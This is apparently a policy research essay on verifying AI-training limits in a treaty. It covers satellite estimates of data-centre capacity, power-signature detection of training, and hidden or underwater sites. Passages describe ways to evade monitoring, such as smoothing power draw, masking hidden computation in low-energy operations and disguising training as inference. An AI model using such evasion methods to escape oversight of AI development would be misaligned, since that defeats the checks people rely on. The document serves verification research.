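In many systems, each chip needs about 1.74 times its rated power once overhead is included. A building with 190 megawatts of IT power can therefore supply about 109,000 chips rated at 1,000 watts each (190,000,000 ÷ 1,740). Multiplying that number by the speed of one chip gives the building's total speed, which Epoch AI divides by the speed of an H100 to get H100-equivalents.

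Cooling units can run at different fan speeds and temperatures, so a unit's true capacity can be anywhere from half to twice the model's estimate. Epoch AI reports that the model's errors have been smaller in practice. The estimates were nearly perfect in the two cases where Epoch AI learned the true cooling capacity. Where it had some other figure for comparison, they were between 77 and 118 percent of that figure. Epoch AI expects an estimate of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. But it adjusted the model partly to fit these reference cases, so sites not used in the adjustment would be a better test of the model's accuracy.

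Mistaking one kind of equipment for another can cause a much larger error. When Epoch AI applied its cooling-tower model to Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, it got 1.5 gigawatts. The units were actually air-cooled condensers, which remove much less heat for their size. The analysts caught the mistake because 1.5 gigawatts was far too much for a building of that size, but they might have missed an error that produced a plausible figure.

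Other evidence can narrow the range. Epoch AI compared six estimates of the power of each building at the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, based on evidence such as the company's statements, the cooling equipment and the number of chips. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch AI settled on 147. The Federation of American Scientists gave a wider range for xAI's Colossus, about 200 to 500 megawatts, compared with a published capacity of 300.

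A treaty can tolerate errors of this size if its limit leaves a wide enough margin for them. Otherwise analysts need on-site measurements to calibrate their estimates, as they did for Soviet bomb yields. For data centers, inspectors could measure power and cooling at a few declared sites, and analysts could use the results to correct their estimates for the rest.

### Huawei's site at Horinger

A Chinese site tests the method better than an American one because an outsider can find fewer permits and press reports to check the images against. Huawei, China's largest developer of AI chips, has a data center campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI estimated the campus's capacity.

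The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings. Those in the north zone have few or no cooling towers, while those in the south and west have many. AI servers tend to use more than ten times as much power in the same space as the industry average, so they need more cooling, and the analysts concluded that the north zone probably holds ordinary computers. That left four apparently complete buildings, whose cooling equipment could support 286 megawatts of IT power.

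By August 2026, three of the four buildings showed signs of operation. The analysts found colored ghosts around some cooling fans at all three, water vapor above a tower at one, and parked cars in front of another. The fourth appeared complete but idle. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the three operating buildings at 170 megawatts and 81,000 H100-equivalents. The largest AI data center had about that much computing capacity in August 2024, according to Epoch AI's record of the largest sites. Colossus 2, the largest today, has about 14 times as much.

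Several of the inputs to this estimate did not come from satellite images:

| Input | Source |
|---|---|
| Number, type and size of cooling units | Satellite images |
| Heat that each unit can remove | Manufacturers' specifications for similar products |
| Which buildings are running | Satellite images |
| Use of the site for AI | Density of cooling in the images, and Huawei documents that describe the servers |
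| Share of server racks in use, about 76% | A reported figure for the whole Horinger district |
| Type of chip | Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's sales, assuming four months from sale to use |
| Speed of the main chip, about 0.76 of an H100 | Huawei's disclosures |
| Completion of the fourth building | A local government announcement |

Adjusting for the share of racks in use reduces the four buildings' 286 megawatts to about 216. That share is for a whole district, however, and Huawei's own buildings may be fuller or emptier than average. Cooling units can show how much heat an owner has prepared for, but a half-empty building may have as many of them as a full one.

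The type of chip has an even larger effect, and the fans on the roof would look the same for any chips that drew the same power. The estimate assumes about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. At 170 megawatts for 81,000 H100-equivalents, the site needs about 2.1 kilowatts for each. An analyst who didn't know the chips and used the common rule of one kilowatt per H100-equivalent would get 170,000, about twice as many. Colossus 2, which has newer American chips, needs only about 0.85 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, and at that rate 170 megawatts would support 200,000.

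Cottier and Bye give a 90 percent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, so both higher figures lie outside it. The interval is this narrow only because they are fairly confident that Huawei uses its own chips in its own data center. Without that knowledge, an analyst would have to allow for different types of chip as well as error in the power estimate. If the true power is within a factor of 1.4 of 170 megawatts, and the chips need 0.85 to 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, the site could have between 58,000 and 280,000 H100-equivalents.

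Chips also improve over time. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that Google's Omaha site has 237 megawatts of IT power and computing capacity equal to 199,000 H100s, and projects 395 megawatts and 904,000 H100-equivalents for the third quarter of 2028. Power would rise by two thirds, while computing capacity would rise to four and a half times its present level. An observer who tracked only the site's cooling equipment would miss most of the growth in computing capacity.

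How much this uncertainty matters depends on the treaty. Aguirre's proposal would forbid machines faster than 10²⁰ FLOP/s. If the three buildings at Horinger count as one machine, and each H100-equivalent as 10¹⁵ operations a second, then 81,000 of them would total 8.1 × 10¹⁹, which is within the limit, while 170,000 would be well over it. The number format can also affect whether the site complies. Epoch AI counts 8-bit operations, which an H100 performs about twice as fast, and by that count even 81,000 would exceed the limit. A treaty with a speed limit would have to specify the format, and inspectors or the owner would have to establish the type of chip.

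The same uncertainty hardly matters under the ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP that Scher and colleagues propose. At 40 percent of peak speed, 81,000 H100-equivalents would reach that limit in less than nine hours and 170,000 in about four, so the site could break the rule overnight in either case. The verifier would still need to know what the chips were computing.

The dates of the images also limited what the analysts could learn. They saw no sign on March 5, 2026 that one of the buildings was operating at full capacity, but by May 12 its fans were turning. It could have started at any time during those 68 days. Epoch AI estimates that the building has about 22,000 H100-equivalents, which could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a day and a half. A government with its own satellites could look much more often, but it would have to watch thousands of sites if the treaty had a low threshold.

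### How visibility falls with size

Horinger is easy to see because it is very large. Koopmanschap and Barten examine how a data center's appearance changes as it gets smaller, assuming the owner is not trying to hide it. The last column of this table adds a comparison with ordinary offices, which need very roughly 100 watts of cooling per square meter on a hot day.

| Capacity | Power | Usual cooling equipment | Office building with the same cooling needs |
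|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | About 10 megawatts | Cooling towers in large arrays, or a large water-cooled chiller plant | 100,000 square meters |
| 1,000 H100-equivalents | About 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers on the roof or beside the building | 10,000 square meters |
| 100 H100-equivalents | About 100 kilowatts | Two to six small air-conditioning units | 1,000 square meters |

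The largest of these three sites would fit in a building of about 2,000 square meters. Large cooling towers are economical only above 5 to 10 megawatts, and Koopmanschap and Barten argue that an array of them beside such a small building is anomalous. In the American statistics they cite, 43 percent of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones.

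Those percentages are weaker evidence than they look, because the United States has several million smaller commercial buildings, and 3 percent of them is still more than 100,000. Cooling per square meter is a better clue. Ten megawatts of cooling for a 2,000-square-meter building is 5,000 watts per square meter, about 50 times what an office needs. Few buildings other than data centers would need that much, though a cryptocurrency mine or some factories might.

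A one-megawatt data center uses the same chillers as hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. In a building of its own, it might still have an unusual amount of cooling for its size. But its owner could just as well put it in part of a factory or office block, with no intention of hiding it, and the building as a whole would then look normal.

Computers that draw 100 kilowatts fit inside a 12-meter shipping container, and their air-conditioning units look like those on 43 percent of American commercial buildings. An aircraft or drone could take sharper photographs than a satellite, from the side as well as from above, but the photographs would still show only the outside of an unremarkable building. The aircraft or drone would also need permission to enter the country's airspace.

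### How well a computer program finds them

The main experimental support for a boundary near 10 megawatts comes from a program for recognizing data centers in satellite images, which Joshua Clymer published in 2025. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every site above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed all four below that size. Those four had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts, and one of the smallest was a university's computing cluster.

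This fits the change in cooling equipment, but four sites are a very small sample. A program that could find half of all small data centers would miss four in a row about one time in 16. The sample also has no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the program could begin to fail at any size in that range. That threshold matters because the proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues corresponds to a facility of about three megawatts.

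Koopmanschap and Barten report a 100 percent detection rate for sites above 10 megawatts but don't say how many sites they tested. If there were only ten, a program that normally missed one large site in ten would still have about a 35 percent chance of finding them all. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents rests on this single analysis and that better methods, including those of intelligence agencies, might find smaller sites.

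A perfect score would not make the program sufficient for a search either, because the score doesn't count false alarms. A program that found every large data center but also flagged one in a thousand ordinary buildings would give analysts 10,000 false alarms to investigate in a country with ten million buildings. The 1949 bomb-detection network had a similar problem on a much smaller scale, with 111 false alerts before the real one.

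Finding data centers is harder than recognizing them in a selected image. Epoch AI warns that it may miss obscure ones, particularly those under 100 megawatts, and that these could together provide a significant amount of computing. Epoch AI's practical limit is therefore about ten times higher than the boundary in Clymer's test, though a government could assign far more people and satellites to the search.

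Premise 4 is strong for the two proposals that would forbid training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP, because breaking that limit within 100 days would take a facility larger than the three operating buildings at Horinger combined. If the limit were 10²⁵ FLOP, a facility that broke it in the same time could be small enough to fall in the range where Clymer's program failed. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the facility's cooling would look like that of a mid-sized office building.

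The number of sites to watch also grows as the threshold falls. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. The first range is probably too low, because it leaves out many Chinese sites and many that companies run for their own use. Most of these data centers had nothing to do with AI, and a verifier enforcing the lowest threshold would have to establish that for each one.

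## Why outside observation cannot tell forbidden training from permitted computing

Suppose two data centers are identical. Each has 170 megawatts of computing equipment and 81,000 H100-equivalents, the same as the estimate for Huawei's three operating buildings at Horinger. One is used to answer questions for millions of users, which the treaty permits, and the other to train a model that the treaty forbids. Premise 5 holds only if something measurable from outside distinguishes the two.

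An ordinary satellite photograph cannot show whether a data center is doing forbidden training or permitted computing, because both kinds of site have the same cooling towers, substations and running fans. Companies also build data centers that can be used for either. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a 150-megawatt Meta site with 83,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, which can run training or inference. The planners assumed the site would run the most power-hungry job, the initial training of a large model, so it would look the same if it only ever served users.

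Training and serving users might produce different daily patterns of power use, because training can run at a steady level for weeks while demand from users falls at night. But the owner can fill the quiet hours with inference that nobody is waiting for, such as processing documents in bulk. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a flat load around the clock as typical of data centers in general, and of cryptocurrency mines and some factories.

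An observer might hope to do better by combining clues. Cankaya (2024), in *Are you secretly training AI?*, argues that power use, cooling and hardware together make large-scale training detectable even if an owner masks some of the individual signs. The argument is theoretical, and it works better for finding AI data centers than for establishing what they do. Each independent clue multiplies the odds that a site is training by this ratio:

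probability of the clue if the site is training ÷ probability of the clue if it is running inference

A 170-megawatt cooling plant is equally likely whether a site is running forbidden training or permitted computing, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and observing the plant doesn't change the odds. Ten such clues wouldn't change them either. To tell the two apart, the observer needs at least one clue that is more likely in one case than in the other.

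### Heat without a record

Training leaves a physical trace in the form of heat, but an observer cannot tell from the heat which computation produced it. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take the second site about nine hours and produce enough heat to evaporate some 2,200 tonnes of water (170 million watts × 31,000 seconds ÷ 2.4 million joules per kilogram). The first site gives off as much heat in the same time by answering questions.

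In 1949 American aircraft collected debris days after the Soviet explosion, and chemists could still tell that a bomb had produced it. An observer who misses a training run cannot collect a sample afterward. The run may leave logs and saved copies of the model on the owner's computers, but the owner can delete them.

The finished model is just as hard to see. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on one small storage drive. It needs no special building, and the owner can copy it elsewhere before anyone asks to visit. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, calls AI systems "trivially copyable" and notes that chips and data centers are the only inputs to AI research with a notable physical footprint. If the owner releases the model, outsiders can test what it can do, but the results are only indirect evidence of a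 violation, because a developer with better algorithms can reach the same ability with fewer FLOP.

### Traffic that stays in the building

The two sites would be easier to tell apart from the inside. In ordinary large-scale training, each chip works on its own share of the data, then all the chips combine their results before the next step. This takes a very fast network. At the Meta site, a back-end network linking the chips can carry 800 gigabits a second for each chip. A chip serving users 10,000 words a second, at six bytes a word, would output about half a megabit a second, less than a millionth of that capacity.

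Inference also uses the fast network, because a large model has to be spread over several chips, but unlike frontier training, it does not need thousands of chips to exchange results at every step. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) therefore lists communication patterns among the possible signs of frontier training, and suggests measuring them at the chips or at the network switches. The chips, the switches and the cables between them are all inside the building.

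A training run spread over several sites is an exception, since some of its traffic has to travel between them. A spy who tapped the connecting cable could measure the volume and timing of that traffic. But companies routinely encrypt such links and also use them to copy data, so heavy traffic would be weak evidence of training.

### The rhythm of a training run

The strongest candidate for an outside signature is the rise and fall of a training cluster's power draw. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, explains the cause. In each training step, the chips first compute intensively and draw close to their maximum power. They then exchange results while many of their circuits wait, so their power can fall almost to the idle level. Because thousands of chips do this together, the whole data center's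 power rises and falls, from more than once a second to once every tens of seconds.

The swings can be enormous. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) gives an example with H100s that draw 700 watts when busy and about 100 when idle, through power supplies that are 90 percent efficient:

(700 − 100) ÷ 0.9 ≈ 667 watts per chip

For 100,000 chips, that is 66.7 megawatts. This is close to a worst case, because it assumes that every chip falls to idle. With a drop of 30 percent, the power draw of the 170-megawatt site in the thought experiment would still swing by about 50 megawatts.

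Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026) reports that inference does not produce regular power fluctuations like those of training. This is partly because users' requests arrive at irregular times and separate groups of chips handle them, so most of the fluctuations cancel. If 1,000 groups each fluctuate independently by 30 percent, the total varies by only about 1 percent (30 ÷ √1,000), compared with the full 30 percent if they all move together.

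So the two sites do differ, but the difference is in their electricity, and hardly any of it reaches the parts that a satellite can see. Suppose that the power rises by 50 megawatts for a third of a second and that the cooling system holds 1,000 tonnes of water. The extra heat would warm the water by about 0.004 °C, even if all of it arrived at once:

(50 million watts × 0.33 seconds) ÷ (1 million kilograms × 4,200 joules per kilogram per degree) ≈ 0.004 °C

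No thermal camera in orbit could see so small a change repeat every second.

The electricity company's ordinary records would not show the rhythm either. Choukse and colleagues say that utilities compare planned with actual use over intervals of 5 to 15 minutes. When a meter averages its readings, the share of a regular swing that survives is:

|sin(π × f × τ)| ÷ (π × f × τ)

where f is the number of swings per second and τ is the averaging time in seconds. For one swing a second and a five-minute average, the share is at most about 0.1 percent, so a 50-megawatt swing would shrink to 50 kilowatts or less.

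The grid carries the rhythm of a training cluster's power use beyond the site. Choukse and colleagues describe how, in January 2019, a faulty power plant in Florida drove an oscillation on the grid with a force of about 200 megawatts until it was taken out of service. In principle, a foreign embassy could use a sensor at a wall socket to look for the much smaller rhythm of a training cluster. But fluctuations from other large loads would make it hard to trace a rhythm to one building. A hidden sensor beside the data center's own power line would have a better chance, though someone would have to plant it on foreign soil. None of these studies tests either idea.

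### What power readings can identify

Researchers have made rapid progress on recognizing training from power data. In 2024, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* described this as likely to be difficult if a state tried to evade detection. Three studies from 2026 are more encouraging, but all rely on sensors at the site.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used once-a-second readings of power, temperature, memory use and other measures that Nvidia chips already provide. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of a single H200 and recorded the current 10 million times a second. In both studies, a program learned from labeled examples to tell training from other work.

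*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes the method that comes closest to observing from outside, because it needs only a meter on the power supply to the whole facility. The program divides a five-minute recording into overlapping 16-second pieces and measures how strongly the power varies at each frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second. It then searches for a strong frequency that persists from piece to piece while drifting slowly, as the pace of a real training run does.

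| Study | Position of the sensor | Test data | Result when nobody hides the training | Result against the hardest disguise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Inside the chip | 1,404 runs on nine types of chip | 98% accuracy | 43% accuracy |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | On one chip's supply cables | 930 ordinary and 680 disguised recordings from one H200 | 97% accuracy | Detects 48 to 88%, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
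| Kimpson and colleagues | On the facility's power supply | Simulated power readings | Detects at least 96% | Detects 27% of five-minute recordings, and 87% of runs within a day |

The last row is the most relevant to remote monitoring and has the weakest evidence. Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real facility. They based the simulated training on published data but had to design the simulated inference themselves. The program's false-alarm rate depends on how well the simulated inference matches real inference.

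The meter must also take at least two readings a second and average over no more than half a second. With one-second averages, the detection rate fell to 32 percent because the high and low parts of each cycle largely cancel out.

Even a perfect meter would detect a rhythm, not training itself. Kimpson and colleagues warn that bulk inference can repeat in similar cycles, and that some chips' own power controls produce a regular fluctuation. A treaty might also permit some training. All four proposals with a FLOP limit allow runs below it, and a one-second rhythm looks much the same on the first day of a small permitted run or a huge forbidden one.

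Some researchers in this area say their measurements need no cooperation from the operator and call them "external", by which they mean outside the chip. The verifier still has to install a meter and protect it from tampering, neither of which a foreign government can do from orbit. Gargiulo and Kulp acknowledge that their probe requires physical access and probably continuous on-site monitoring.

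### Operators already smooth the rhythm

Electricity companies have their own reasons to want the rhythm removed. A load that rises and falls at the wrong frequency can set off vibrations in turbine generator shafts or oscillations along transmission lines, and can damage equipment. Choukse and colleagues give an example of a utility rule that limits variation at frequencies between 0.1 and 20 cycles a second. Most of the swings they measured in training were within that range, between 0.2 and 3 cycles a second.

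They describe three remedies. Software can give the chips extra work during the pauses, controls built into the chips can limit how fast and how far the power falls, and batteries or other storage in the racks can absorb the swings.

Meta uses the first. A small program runs constantly on each chip and performs meaningless multiplications whenever the real work slows. It can draw nearly 800 watts per chip, and it draws less when the training job needs the circuits. Engineers turn it on with a single setting. Ardestani and colleagues report that the program completely removed the training pulses on a cluster that spanned a whole data center region, while slowing applications by less than 3 percent.

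Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* describes a similar program. It also reports that some newer Nvidia racks have built-in smoothing hardware, which wears out in one to two years. In *EasyRider*, Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues (2026) present an energy storage system for racks that needs no change to the training software. They tested it on a 10-kilowatt prototype.

Kimpson and colleagues conclude that hiding training from a power meter is expensive. The best disguise they found varies the amount of work in each step, and in a small-scale test it took 93 percent more computation to reach the same result. Smoothing the power draw would cost far less, and the operator may have to do it anyway. They acknowledge that a large enough energy store would flatten the load and that they did not simulate one. A verifier could then move the meter between the energy store and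 the chips, which is deeper inside the site.

Running extra work on the chips may hide training less effectively than storage does. When Kimpson and colleagues simulated an operator who raised the power during the pauses, their program still detected every run. Meta's engineers smoothed their cluster's power use to protect the grid, and a sensitive meter might still detect a ripple too small to harm a generator. Testing the program on power data from a cluster like Meta's would help settle whether extra work can hide training.

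An observer without a meter has little chance of telling forbidden training from permitted computing by a data center's power draw, and smoothing that draw removes most of that chance. A flat load would not be suspicious, because the electricity company asked for it. A treaty that banned smoothing as deliberate concealment would put the grid at risk.

### Training that consists largely of inference

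The thought experiment assumed that training and inference are different activities. Reinforcement learning, a common way of improving a model after its initial training, combines them. The model attempts practice tasks, such as programming problems, and a program or another model grades the attempts. The developer then adjusts the model to make successful attempts more likely. Producing the attempts is inference, and the chips do the same work as when the model answers a user.

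A rough calculation shows how much of the chips' time this can take. If a model uses N parameters to produce each token (a word or part of a word), producing one takes about 2N FLOP. Learning from a token takes about 6N, which is 2N to process it and 4N to work out the adjustments. Chips usually produce text less efficiently than they learn from it, because they spend much of the time waiting for data from memory. Suppose that they reach 10 percent of their peak speed when producing text and 40 percent when learning:

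time producing : time learning = 2N ÷ 0.1 : 6N ÷ 0.4 = 20 : 15

Inference then takes 57 percent of the chips' time. If the developer learns from only one attempt in four, the ratio becomes 80 to 15 and inference takes 84 percent.

Such a run can look like a service for users. Many groups of chips each produce attempts at their own pace, so their fluctuations largely cancel. The adjustments may come minutes apart or take place on a small separate group of chips. The facility-meter method covers only cycles of about 0.6 to 3.3 seconds, so it could miss adjustments that are minutes apart.

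Some of the disguises in the chip-level studies insert a little training into a lot of inference. In Gargiulo and Kulp's tests, the operator's disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 percent, partly because the added inference was useless. In reinforcement learning, inference is part of the training process, so mixing it with the rest of training need not waste any computing.

The adjustments to the model could even happen at another site. The first site would send out text and occasionally receive a new version of the model. A two-terabyte version would take less than three minutes to arrive over a 100-gigabit-per-second link. While a chip is generating the solution to a programming problem, permitted and forbidden work may be physically identical. The difference is whether someone later uses the solution to train a model.

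The second site would need only 51 minutes to reach the 10²³ FLOP limit that Scher and colleagues propose for further training of an existing model. To apply such a limit to reinforcement learning, the treaty would have to specify whether the practice attempts count toward the total, and a verifier would have to know which inference produced them.

### What capacity can show about a FLOP limit

If an observer can estimate a site's capacity but not its activity, the remaining question is how long the site would need to break the limit. At 40 percent of peak speed, the second site performs:

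81,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 3.24 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second

Dividing a limit by this speed gives the shortest run that could break it. The third column repeats the calculation using Horinger's 90 percent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents.

| Limit | Time needed with 81,000 H100-equivalents | Range of times | Share of the site's capacity over a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 8.6 hours | 5 to 19 hours | 0.1% |
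| 10²⁵ FLOP | 3.6 days | 2 to 8 days | 1% |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 36 days | 21 to 80 days | 10% |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 357 days | 205 to 804 days | 98% |

Capacity is useful evidence under the highest limit. A site that opened a month ago cannot have reached 10²⁷ FLOP by itself. To be safe, the observer should assume that the chips run at full peak speed, which shortens the time needed to 143 days, and that they use a number format twice as fast, which shortens it to 71. A site younger than 71 days therefore cannot have reached the limit alone. An older site might have, but only by devoting most of its capacity to the run, so proof that it spent half its time serving users would be considerable evidence that it did not.

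Under a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, the same proof would be almost useless. The site could serve users with 99 percent of its capacity all year and break the limit with the rest. Breaking the limit would take about 800 H100-equivalents and less than two megawatts. The facility-meter study tested no training run that used less than 20 percent of the computing load, so it does not show that a meter would detect one using 1 percent.

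Counting the electricity would not solve this either. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, asked how much extra computation an operator could hide from a power meter that never makes an error. The difficulty is that operations do not all cost the same:

energy used = number of operations × energy per operation + overhead

On Nvidia's A100 chips, the same type of calculation used about 1.1 to 2.2 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, depending largely on the numbers being multiplied. An operator could therefore do the declared work with numbers that need little energy and use the energy saved for hidden work. In one test, total energy use looked normal even with hidden operations amounting to 41 percent of the chip's capacity.

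The theoretical ceiling on hidden work was 116 percent of the chip's capacity. It exceeds 100 percent because hidden work can use a faster number format. This figure overstates the danger, since the operations that use the least energy in the calculation are multiplications by zero, which train nothing. The ceiling fell to 5.9 percent under several favorable assumptions, including that the verifier can repeat the declared work and that the hidden work uses as much energy as realistic AI computation. But 5.9 percent of the second site's peak capacity would still reach 10²⁵ FLOP in 24 days.

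An observer also cannot rule out forbidden training by assessing each site separately. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that groups of as few as about 5,000 chips might together carry out a large training run. Ten sites like the second one could reach 10²⁷ FLOP in about 36 days if they worked together without losing efficiency. The relevant capacity is therefore the total across all the sites a state could connect, including any it has not declared.

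Premise 5 fails for declared data centers under the lower limits, and under the highest limit, capacity gives only temporary assurance. A treaty could avoid this by limiting the capacity of each site, much as the 1972 negotiators limited missile silos because satellites could count them. But to keep a site from reaching 10²⁵ FLOP in less than a year, the treaty would have to cap it at about 800 H100-equivalents. A cap that low would outlaw the large data centers that serve users today, and the sites it allowed would be too small for satellites to find reliably.

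## Finding data centers that a state has hidden

Premise 6 is that hiding the signature is too hard or too costly for a state that wants to cheat. Horinger and the other known sites are little help in testing this premise.

Koopmanschap and Barten also consider owners who conceal their sites. They conclude that in that case nobody could confidently rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although one at the upper end would be difficult to hide.

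At 40 percent of peak speed, sites of those sizes could reach the proposed limits in these times:

| Limit | Hidden site with 10,000 H100-equivalents | Hidden site with 100,000 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 289 days | 29 days |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 8 years | 289 days |

A treaty with the highest limit could survive a hidden site of 10,000 H100-equivalents. A treaty with either of the two lowest could not.

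Koopmanschap and Barten reach their conclusion by reviewing the methods of detection and finding a gap in each. Photographs work when a building's cooling equipment looks out of place. Electricity records are available only if the power company shares them, and some data centers generate their own power. Even with the records, an analyst could mistake a data center's steady load for a cryptocurrency mine's, and the American government has identified 137 such mines with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 megawatts. Vibration and noise sensors might help with an underground site, but they have to be placed near it, so an analyst could use them to confirm a suspicion but not to search a whole country.

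The range of 10,000 to 100,000 is a judgment, not the result of a trial in which one team hid sites and another looked for them. Koopmanschap and Barten say that their estimates for active concealment are very uncertain and that it needs more study.

Analysts may be unable to rule out a hidden site without having reason to think there is one. The formula for Genetrix's empty photographs applies here. Suppose analysts think there is a 20 percent chance that a state has a hidden site. If their search would find such a site 90 percent of the time and it finds nothing, the chance falls to about 2 percent. If concealment cuts the search's success rate to 50 percent, finding nothing lowers the chance only to 11 percent.

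### Data centers on the seabed

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines one possible hiding place, the underwater data center, in detail. This is a set of sealed capsules on the seabed, cooled by seawater and connected to the shore by cable. Microsoft ran one capsule off Orkney, Scotland, from 2018 to 2020. It held 864 servers, drew 240 kilowatts and contained no AI chips of the kind used for frontier training. The Chinese company Highlander has commercial capsules off Hainan and a larger, partly submerged facility near Shanghai, which was running at 2.3 megawatts in May 2026.

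A training run on 100,000 H100s would need far more power. The chips alone draw about 70 megawatts. Servers and network switches bring the total to about 150, and newer, denser hardware could raise it to 200. Disclosures from CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips in data centers on land, support the 150-megawatt figure. Epoch AI calculated from them that each H100 needs 1,472 watts including the surrounding equipment, or 147 megawatts for 100,000.

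Undersea power cables already carry much larger loads than an underwater site like this would need, and the sea provides plenty of cooling. If each capsule drew two megawatts, more than anyone has independently verified underwater, the site would need 75 to 100 capsules spread over roughly 2 to 9 hectares.

Once it was running, its heat would be hard to notice. The warming of the water is approximately:

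temperature rise = heat per second ÷ (heat capacity of water × speed of current × width of site × depth of mixing)

A cubic meter of seawater absorbs about 4 million joules for each degree that it warms. Suppose that the site releases 200 megawatts, that it is 100 meters wide, and that a current of half a meter per second mixes the heat through the top 10 meters of water:

200,000,000 ÷ (4,000,000 × 0.5 × 100 × 10) = 0.1 °C

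Sea surface temperature naturally varies by 0.3 to 0.5 °C even in the steadier ocean basins. Satellites have tracked warm water from a South Korean nuclear power station for 100 kilometers, but that station is about 30 times as powerful and releases its water at the surface. Teague and colleagues think a satellite would have a good chance of detecting the warm water only where the water is shallow or calm. They calculate a rise of 0.7 to 2.4 °C in a lake.

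Sound is slightly more promising. Transformers hum at twice the frequency of the electricity supply, which is 100 or 120 cycles a second. Teague and colleagues estimate the whole site's hum at 127 to 147 decibels, on the scale used underwater, one meter from the source. In shallow water the level falls by about 15 × log₁₀(distance in meters), and a listener needs about 75 decibels to pick it out from the noise of shipping. For a source in the middle of their range:

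distance = 10^((137 − 75) ÷ 15) ≈ 14,000 meters

They estimate a practical range of 5 to 20 kilometers, allowing for the seabed and the weather. A state's territorial sea extends 22 kilometers from its coast, so the listener would probably have to place a sensor inside it. The U.S. Navy's long-range listening network can detect sounds from much farther away, but it relies on the deep sound channel that Ewing studied, and little sound from shallow coastal water reaches that channel.

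Identifying the source of a sound is a problem here, as it was for Mogul. Ships' generators, pumping stations and wind farms hum at the same frequencies as a data center, and a single offshore wind turbine, at about 156 decibels, is louder than the entire data center is estimated to be. Telling them apart would probably require sending an underwater vehicle with sonar into the other state's waters.

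Satellite cameras and radar cannot detect a capsule 35 meters down, but they can detect the work of putting it there. The capsules are pressure vessels, and building them takes skills similar to those needed for full-sized submarines, which only 14 to 17 countries can build. About 60 ships lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle heavy power cables. These ships carry transponders that broadcast their position. If a crew turns the transponder off, radar satellites can still spot the ship, a method already used to enforce sanctions and fishing rules.

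Ships would have to return to an undersea data center for repairs. Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. If interruptions rise in proportion to the number of chips, a run on 100,000 would have one every half hour. Software can deal with many of these, but technicians often have to reseat or clean an optical connection by hand. With current designs, they would have to raise the capsule to do this. Microsoft's undersea servers failed only an eighth as often as similar ones on land, partly because the capsule was filled with dry nitrogen, but Teague and colleagues do not expect nitrogen to prevent faults in the optical links. A state could install many spare parts instead, but this would be very expensive and involve long delays.

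They conclude that a working site might escape notice, but that observers watching the shipyards and cable ships would be much more likely to catch it during construction or repair. This monitoring would fail if the cable was laid before the treaty took effect or the work looked like an ordinary commercial project.

Teague and colleagues think a cheating state would more likely choose land, either underground or in a building that looks like an ordinary industrial one. Technicians could reach the equipment, and deliveries and staff would attract little attention. They analyze land sites in less depth, so this ranking is less well supported than their findings about the sea. It is still plausible, because monitoring the seabed means watching a few dozen ships, while thousands of firms can put up a building. In a data center on land, only the chips are comparably scarce.

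### Counting chips

This is why *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommended in 2024 that verifiers concentrate on tracking chips rather than on looking for secret data centers. The principle is simple subtraction:

chips that could be hidden = chips made − chips accounted for

Koopmanschap and Barten apply it to Epoch AI's public estimates. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, 15.7 million can be traced to the company that owns them. These figures are probably in H100-equivalents rather than physical chips, since Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025.

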